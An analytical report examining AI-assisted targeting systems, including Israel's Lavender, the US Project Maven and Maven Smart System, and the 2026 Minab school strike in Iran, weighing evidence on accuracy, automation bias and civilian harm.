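The strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 is a clear example, and its uncertainty had little to do with software. The target was Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander in a tunnel. An officer told Haaretz that the army knew Biari was beneath several large buildings but not which one, so it decided to bring all of them down with people still inside. Other officers had told the planners that Biari was killing soldiers at that moment. The request went up to the chief of staff because of the expected toll, which was roughly 100 killed or wounded according to Haaretz and about 300 casualties according to Le Monde. Le Monde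 gives the number killed as 126, including 68 children, while one of the officers recalled about 250. Those involved expected heavy casualties, and whether killing Biari justified them is a question of proportionality.

Some deaths were accidents in the ordinary sense. On 10 October 2023, a strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. Abraham's sources describe other strikes in which the target had left home and nobody checked again before the bomb fell.

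The men Lavender wrongly marked are harder to classify. According to the sources, the army knew that about one target in ten would be wrong and chose to go ahead. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. Whether accepting such a rate amounts to criminal intent is a separate legal question.

Two officers defended the practice. One argued that nobody has time in a war to investigate every junior militant, so the army has to accept some error. The other, B., said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The Haaretz testimonies give B.'s argument some support, because they describe untrained reservists in the targeting directorate who marked anyone displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook. Lavender may well have been more accurate than those reservists.

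In earlier wars, the army had marked a few dozen senior commanders as targets, each after a long investigation. Once it decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, it needed automation to produce the names. Without Lavender, it would have had a far shorter list that people had checked, so that is the fair comparison for Lavender's tens of thousands of names, a tenth of them wrong.

How much of the destruction the software caused is a separate question. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made targets available at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. According to TRT Haber's summary of the article, when the chief of staff reported 48 hours into the bombing that 1,500 targets had been struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not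 5,000 and told him to flatten buildings with whatever he had.

If that account is accurate, the demand for targets came first. The early strikes fit this order. Half of the targets in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which sources say it bombs mainly to put pressure on civilians. Lavender's lists did not get general approval until more than a week later. The software's main contribution may have been to keep the campaign going. In 2014 and 2021, the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value within weeks.

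### The military's investigations

By August 2026 the Israeli military had examined only about 150 cases, and no senior officer had stood trial, according to TRT Haber's summary of Ben Daniel. Asharq Al-Awsat, citing Le Monde, reports that a similar number of incidents were referred to military prosecutors and that at least two led to criminal proceedings. Even if all 150 cases concerned air strikes, they would equal 1% of the 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days of the war.

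Numbers alone do not prove that the investigations are a sham, since many of those strikes hit rocket launchers, tunnels and armed men. The more basic problem is that an investigator may find no violation, because the rules themselves allowed civilian deaths. An officer who approved a strike expected to kill 12 civilians when the limit was 15 followed the rules. A. said that the army's international law department had given "sweeping approval" for such allowances. That department belongs to the Military Advocate General's corps, which also decides on prosecutions, so lawyers would have to investigate a policy that their colleagues had approved.

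Wrong identifications can also disappear from the records. According to TRT Haber's summary, when the army killed someone the software had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If it did, it recorded each mistake as a success, and nobody could use those records to measure the error rate.

The army has acted quickly when outsiders could show who the victims were. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers, six of them foreigners, in clearly marked cars. Within days the army called the attack a grave mistake, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders. If the software wrongly marked a father in Gaza, his family would struggle even to learn why the bomb fell. Sada El-Balad reports that since *Naza* appeared, the army has been checking whether the soldiers who spoke in it revealed secret information.

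### The international courts

The International Criminal Court tries individuals and is meant to step in only when a state does not genuinely investigate for itself. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister. The main charges concern starvation and the blocking of aid. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks intentionally directed at civilians, but said the prosecution's material supported findings on only two incidents. Israel, which is not a member of the court, disputes its jurisdiction. In July 2025 the judges refused to withdraw the warrants, but the court cannot try either man unless he is arrested or surrenders.

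At the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, South Africa has accused Israel of violating the Genocide Convention. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence, but did not decide whether Israel had committed any such acts. In 2025 the court extended the deadline for Israel's written defence to January 2026, so a final judgment was still some way off.

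South Africa's genocide case against Israel is a poor way to judge a targeting system. The court's jurisdiction in the case covers only genocide, so South Africa has to prove an intent to destroy Palestinians in Gaza as a group. Strikes made with a reckless error rate or an excessive allowance for civilian deaths would not prove that intent on their own, though South Africa could still cite a long pattern of them as evidence.

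## Project Maven and the evidence on civilian harm

Project Maven is the US Defense Department's programme for using AI to find military targets, and Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it. Palantir and some of Maven's developers say the technology protects civilians. That claim is hard to test because the Pentagon rarely discloses even which American strikes used AI. By contrast, Israeli officers who used Lavender have given an error rate for it.

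### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes the first demonstration, in which a model trained by a startup for $120,000 put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in real use by the end of the year.

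The team met the deadline in Somalia, where American special forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The software examined each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered when it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too much, and the operators soon stopped using it.

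Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on his shoulder. Opinions began to change when, during a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. Even so, according to Kraus, more than half of the software's detections were wrong.

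Google supplied some early algorithms but did not renew its contract after employees protested. Cukor turned to Palantir for a single screen showing all the data, which became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible targets, as many as 267 in a day. Every American combatant command now has the system, and NATO bought its own version in 2025.

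The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. Military Times puts the contract at $1.3 billion. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so neither figure shows what it has paid. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the system become a program of record, a formally approved purchase with an entry in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network.

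### What the parts do

Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can confirm or correct the label. The platform puts these detections on one map with radar, intercepted signals and other data. It drew on 179 sources at CENTCOM in 2024. Cukor said analysts had previously spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

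The map also outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. The outlines are accurate only if someone has entered each site correctly. A model that recognises tanks will not detect that a building inside an old military compound has become a school, so the age of the data matters in the Minab case.

When a user selects a detected object as a target, the software suggests and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

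In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to Maven. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson explained that the model does not find targets in images but speeds up the work around them. A former Maven official told her that such models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action. Military Times also says that Claude ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents and describes no such drafting, so the claim about legal justifications needs better evidence. The Pentagon has moved to replace Claude after a contract dispute with Anthropic, but it has approached other companies for similar models.

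In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

A person still approves each target, but the approval can be quick. One officer described agreeing with the software in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system, though the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such software.

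### How accurate it is

The published figures are second-hand. Military Times and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* repeat test results that Bloomberg published in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an article from the American news site The Intercept, and that article takes earlier figures from Manson's book.

| System | Conditions | Result | Relayed by |
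|---|---|---|---|
| First Maven models | Drone video in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First Maven models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Detection accuracy below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Maven, by 2024 | Tests, all conditions together | About 60% of objects correctly identified, against 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
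| Maven, by 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | Military Times |
| A separate experimental Air Force system, 2021 | Real conditions | About 25%, while rating its own confidence at 90% | Military Times |

The Air Force result gives reason to distrust scores like the 0.91 on the officer's screen in the port-town example. A general said the Air Force system had been trained on the wrong data. Maven's training data was also skewed. It came disproportionately from deserts, and Maven did worse elsewhere.

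The 60% figure measures how often Maven correctly identified an object, but not how often it marked something that was not a target, which is a false positive. A false positive might put a farmer's lorry on a list of missile launchers, and the farmer's life would then depend on somebody removing it. Maven can also fail to mark a real object, which is a miss. If it misses a launcher, the launcher may survive and fire. If it misses two people standing beside the launcher, the estimate of civilian deaths will be too low, and nothing on the screen will prompt anyone to look again.

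An army might use software that is less accurate than its own analysts because the software can scan footage they don't have time to watch. Suppose drones film 100 launchers, but analysts can watch only a tenth of the footage. At 84% accuracy, they find about eight launchers. Software that scans all the footage at 60% accuracy marks 60 launchers, and if the analysts then check only its marks and confirm 84% of the correct ones, they end up with about 50. That is about six times as many targets, but the software also produces false positives from ten times as much footage.

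The advantage disappears when people have time to watch everything, as they might before a planned attack on one house. Analysts alone would then find 84 of the 100. If they looked only at what the software had marked, they would again find about 50. Software helps most here as an additional check, and only if the analysts keep looking for what it has missed.

All these figures date from 2024 or earlier. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then, which is plausible given how much computer vision has improved generally, but it gives no newer error rates.

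### The case that it saves lives

In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another team member had seen American forces attack their own side in 2011 and told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

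This argument has some merit. Software that notices a child in a courtyard before a missile is fired could save that child's life, and it doesn't get tired after hours of watching an empty road. But object detection helps when people fail to see somebody, and much less when they have seen him clearly and are wrong about who he is. No published test with the original video supports either claim about those past strikes, so both remain guesses. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives without specifying how. Kraus thinks it is easy to say how, but agrees that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

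Palantir adds an argument about deterrence. Its spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, that Maven's technology is critical to avoiding wars and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in November 2026 that Palantir's products "are built to avoid war", according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, makes the narrower claim that AI helps leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react.

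Faster decisions and fewer civilian deaths are separate matters, as a simple identity shows:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

Better identification should reduce civilian deaths per strike, but faster targeting tends to increase the number of strikes. If software cut civilian deaths per strike by a third and the force carried out twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by a third. A supporter could answer that faster attacks may also end a war sooner, or that a feared army fights fewer wars. Either could be true, but nobody can show it by counting deaths in individual strikes.

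### The Barisha strike

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

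Shabibi identifies the vehicle as the one carrying Barakat, a 35-year-old man. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that two friends were driving him home from an olive press, where all three worked as labourers. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only with Manson's book in 2026, so nobody could have asked about it when the military first reviewed the claim.

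If this account is right, Maven did what its designers wanted. It found a vehicle, which would count as a success in an accuracy test. But Maven only draws attention to a vehicle, so people had to judge whether the men inside were civilians, with little time and in the middle of a raid. Without Maven, the vehicle might have driven away unnoticed. If it had carried armed men coming to help al-Baghdadi, the same detection might have saved American lives, and the case for Maven rests on detections like that.

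### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's larger aim was to see how civilian harm changed after Maven arrived. Airwars published the study on 18 November 2026, and The Intercept ran it the same day as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson's reporting, Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, so the study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The table below gives the figures relayed by Bot Mutiny, plus a last row calculated from them.

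| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths rose by 54, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 are due to more deaths per strike.

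That higher toll bears on precision, but it is weak evidence. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Those proportions differ by roughly six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance alone could explain the difference. A single strike on a crowded place could also account for the 19 deaths.

The Intercept itself names other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. Even without AI, looser rules could easily produce more strikes and more deaths per strike.

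Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which linked civilian harm to the rules for authorising strikes. The investigation also used Airwars' data, so it is not fully independent. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a senior Somali security official said there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes". If he was right, better detection of vehicles would not have shown who was in them.

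The timing also makes the comparison less reliable. The rules changed before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes months under both strict and loose rules. The "after" period probably includes strikes that did not involve Maven, because the operators stopped using it at first. It would be fairer to compare the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months afterwards, but that would leave few strikes to count.

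The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that broad criteria risk attributing other countries' strikes to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in its better-supported incidents. The study's two minimums total 104 deaths over four years, more than Airwars' lower figure for the whole campaign, so the study seems to include some weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its records. The US military had confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, which is probably too low.

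So the study cannot separate Maven's effect from that of looser rules. Shabibi's carefully worded finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is still sound. The Intercept's headline is also literally true, but readers could take it to mean that AI caused the rise, which the figures do not show. The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. The results also concern software that barely worked, so they are weak evidence about the system American forces used in Iran in 2026.

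### What data would decide the matter

The most useful missing record is a list of strikes showing whether Maven was involved and what it did, since finding a target nobody had seen is different from displaying one that analysts had chosen months earlier. For each strike, a researcher would also need the rules in force, the predicted number of civilian deaths, and the number that an investigation on the ground later found. Records of cancelled attacks matter just as much, because a count of the dead doesn't include the lives saved when Maven shows a family in a courtyard and the crew holds fire.

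More than 60 sites had used Maven by the end of 2018, and they presumably started at different times. Researchers could therefore make a fair comparison between units that had it and units that did not yet, in the same months and under the same rules. To detect a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of strikes that harm civilians, they would need about 900 strikes with Maven and 900 without, by a standard calculation, while Somalia had 217 in both periods combined.

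The 2026 war with Iran offers thousands of cases, but there may be no comparison group if Maven was used in nearly all of them. Researchers could instead compare targets that the software proposed with targets that analysts had chosen and checked beforehand. They would have to account for the different risks that moving launchers and fixed bases carry. They would also need Maven's false-positive and miss rates by terrain and weather, including how often it misses people.

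Official information is becoming scarcer. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the US command for Africa stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. Military Times cites a report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut CENTCOM's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. But the Pentagon can still produce such counts when the law requires them. In a report Congress required, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Congress could require the same report to state which strikes used Maven and for what purpose.

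## How the Minab school came to be struck

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south. More than 150 people died, most of them children. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that American forces had hit the school by mistake, using outdated data that still marked the building as a military target.

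The Pentagon had not published its full investigation by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. Articles about ignored warnings mostly repeat a CNN report of 7 July that relied on three sources, and articles about over-reliance on AI mostly repeat Bloomberg's reporting. The satellite pictures are firmer evidence because several organisations have examined them separately.

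### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures examined by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, dated the wall to 2015 and found a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. Pictures from December 2025 show dozens of children in the yard, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of the CNN report by the Turkish news site Harici.

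The school still had some connection with the base. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from the surrounding area. This did not make the school a lawful target, since children are civilians whatever their parents do. The school was less than 100 yards from military buildings, and an analyst who already believed it was part of the base could easily have missed the fence.

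### The 2019 note and the old database

According to Bloomberg's sources in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official database used to develop targets. The remark never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

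It is unclear how explicit the remark was. Bloomberg's sources describe a remark about changes at the site, while an American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike. A note about a new wall might only have prompted a closer look, but a note that the building was a school should have put it on the no-strike list. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a July letter why the analyst's concern went unheeded and the military kept revalidating the target.

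The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, oversees MIDB and is responsible for its replacement, a platform with AI features called the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). MARS is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

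Each site in the target database has a reference number and an organisation responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the organisation responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. If insiders are unsure who maintained the entry, each organisation could have left the job to the other. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

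A similar mistake happened in 1999 without any AI. During the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much work.

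Accounts differ somewhat on how old the Minab data was. CNN's sources say that many of the records, including the one for the IRGC facility beside the school, were more than ten years old. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says that the imagery was seven years old. Both could be right if the written entry was older than the image. But an image from about 2019 would have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. In that case, the reviewers had good enough evidence but interpreted it according to an old label, much as the crew of the Vincennes believed reports that a climbing airliner was a diving fighter.

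### The warnings before the strike

Both databases flagged records that needed updating before use. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Harici reports that a target could enter the strike list only with a senior officer's approval, so somebody must have accepted the old data or not looked at the warning. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

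Officials cited by Bloomberg said the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault cut the time for finalising targets. The New Indian Express, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the collapse of negotiations shortly before the war left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

Analysts could not refresh every record in time, so they began with mobile missile launchers and with aircraft that threatened American forces. They put fixed sites in lower tiers, according to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*. This order makes military sense, since a launcher can move within the hour and then kill someone. But the use of a fixed site can also change, and analysts will not know unless they check it again.

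The warnings may not have been very informative. They indicated that data was old, but apparently didn't identify any particular building as a school. If most of the Iranian records carried the same warning, it would not have helped an officer pick out the dangerous ones, and people who dismiss hundreds of identical alerts soon stop reading them. This makes the decision easier to understand, but the decision was still unsafe. If 1,000 targets rest on old records and one in a hundred has since become civilian (an invented rate), a commander who approves the whole list should expect about ten mistaken strikes, without knowing which targets they will hit.

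Bloomberg's sources say that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed target, and that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. That is hard to reconcile with commanders knowingly taking a gamble. If each of the five groups had an independent one-in-two chance of spotting a wrong label, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. But if they all relied on the same database entry, their agreement would add almost no evidence that the label was right, and they would all miss the error whenever the entry was wrong.

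Target vetting would have checked the entry itself, but it is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether anyone requested it for the Minab site. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

### The morning of 28 February

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The Associated Press reports that teachers learned at around 9:40 a.m. that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to pick up their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45. But Abdollah Karyanipak, whose sons, aged seven and eight, both died, told the Washington Post that he arrived at around 11:20 and was waiting by the front door when the first missile hit.

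Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. The Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. Just Security reports that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession while 170 to 264 pupils were present. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself, but its analysis of satellite images shows damage to at least five buildings in the wider compound.

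The early accounts also disagree about what the missiles were meant to hit. One person told the Washington Post that the school building was itself an approved target, identified as a factory. Another said that a nearby arms depot was on the target list, but did not know whether the missiles had missed it or the planners had mistaken the school for it. The New York Times' sources say the DIA had coded the school building as a military target. That explanation fits the evidence of a precise hit better than a missed shot does.

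Reported death tolls vary by source and date. Early American coverage, such as OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), reported at least 165 civilians killed. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. The table shows the main figures that include information about who died.

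| Who gives the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as CNN and others quote them | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Iranian officials, as quoted on 11 March by The New York Times | At least 175 people, most of them children |
| Amnesty International | 156 people, including 120 children |
| Airwars | 157 people named, of whom 123 were children and 34 adults; at most 168 in all |
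| Los Angeles Times, June | An estimated 120 children; nearly 200 people in all |

Airwars' count of the children is the most reliable, because its researchers spent months matching names to identities. The figure of 168 children looks too high. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a copy of a Military Times article, cites UN and Iranian officials for 168 as the total killed, which is also Airwars' upper limit. Most likely, somebody repeated the total as a count of children, though a few unidentified victims could still raise the known number. The 34 adults included 26 staff and five parents.

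### What officials said about AI

In March, officials mostly blamed people and old data. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused the error, but officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that the strike was probably a common wartime human error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare more pictures and search more public information than the analysts did.

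The September accounts of the unreleased investigation describe a larger role for AI. Officials cited by Bloomberg, whose report the Hindustan Times summarised, said some CENTCOM personnel relied too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. They also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

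These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The officials who spoke in March denied that a program had caused the error, while those who spoke in September described how people had used a program that may have worked as designed. Much of the public argument also fails to separate three claims that need different evidence: that AI chose the school, that AI failed to catch the error, and that people missed it while working at a pace that AI made possible.

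### Whether AI chose the school

The best evidence that AI software played a part in the strike is the Washington Post's report that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Iran's chargé d'affaires at the UN, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council in November that Maven and Claude had done such work on 28 February, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). But he was citing published reports, so his statement doesn't independently confirm them. Both accounts describe the campaign as a whole, and neither shows what part, if any, the software played in targeting the school.

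Sources' accounts of the building suggest human error. Its military label came from the DIA and dated from when it belonged to the base. CENTCOM created the coordinates from that information, according to The New York Times and two sources quoted in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a target list, since the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Albergotti adds that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while it selects fixed sites like this one in advance.

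This makes it unlikely that an AI system misclassified the school as a naval facility, but software could still have had a smaller part in choosing it. The database held thousands of entries, and this one could have reached the list for the first day through an old war plan, a planner working through the IRGC navy's bases, or Maven's ranking. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was among them. The record of who or what nominated the site, and when, would show whether software was involved.

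### Whether AI failed to catch the error

No software stopped the strike, but that is an AI failure in more than a loose sense only if someone intended the software to look for errors of that kind. Palantir's reply is persuasive about the data, which belonged to the military, but less complete about why CENTCOM's staff expected Maven to flag problems. It matters whether they got that idea from the company, from their own training or from each other.

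After the strike became known, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed, a source told Bloomberg. The tools show that such a check was technically possible, at least within months of the strike, but not that the military had asked for one beforehand or that Palantir had promised one.

If the September accounts are right, CENTCOM's staff showed a form of automation bias when they took the absence of an alert to mean that the data was current. The Patriot crews in 2003 showed a different form when they believed a symbol on a screen. Relying on the absence of an alert is a harder habit to break because staff see nothing to question, and they can guard against it only by knowing exactly what the software checks for.

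This explanation also does not quite fit CNN's. CNN's sources say the databases carried warnings, while Bloomberg's sources describe staff who were waiting for Maven to produce one. The sources may be describing different people, with commanders overriding the warnings while more junior staff trusted Maven. Or Maven may have imported the entries without their warnings. That would be a fault in how someone had connected the systems, and Palantir's statement that its software was not to blame would then need a closer look. Seeing the Minab entry as it appeared in Maven the day before the war would help settle this.

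The military already had software that might have detected the wall. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that if they see an anomaly, they can request a detailed computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Military experts told him it was unclear whether anyone had requested one. Under this procedure, the software isn't used when reviewers miss an anomaly, which is when it would be most useful.

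### Whether AI set the pace

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two people familiar with the tools told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Airwars, in an analysis cited by the Associated Press, found that more targets were hit in the opening days of this war than at the start of other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza.

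There is good evidence that AI helped make the campaign's pace possible. This is the best supported of the three claims, and it fits what officials said in March and September. It remains uncertain whether a slower campaign would have spared the school.

Without Maven, commanders might have attacked fewer targets on the first day, or nearly as many with even less checking. The administration ordered an overwhelming assault, and the software did not set the deadline. A fixed site with coordinates already on file also needs the least help from software. If planners had been forced to shorten the target list, they might have dropped the site as a low priority or kept it because it was easy to strike.

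Faster planning need not reduce checking, because people can spend the time they save on checks. If comparing a database entry with a current satellite picture and a public map takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. At an hour per target, it would take 125 analysts one shift. Both durations are guesses, but The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at combatant commands.

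Those analysts had other work, including thousands of records to update and mobile launchers to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and the arithmetic suggests there was time for at least a brief check of each fixed site. The pace made thorough vetting very difficult, but somebody also decided to use the time that software saved to attack more targets.

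### Whether a check against public maps would have worked

Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking every target against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. The program would search for schools, hospitals and similar places listed near the target's coordinates and send any match to a person for review.

The school was easy to find in public sources. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, and it had its own website and was active on social media. A listing may give only a street address, and mapping software can place an address some distance from the real building, but a small error would hardly have mattered here. A marker 100 yards off might have fallen on the naval base, and a school shown there would also have been a reason to look again.

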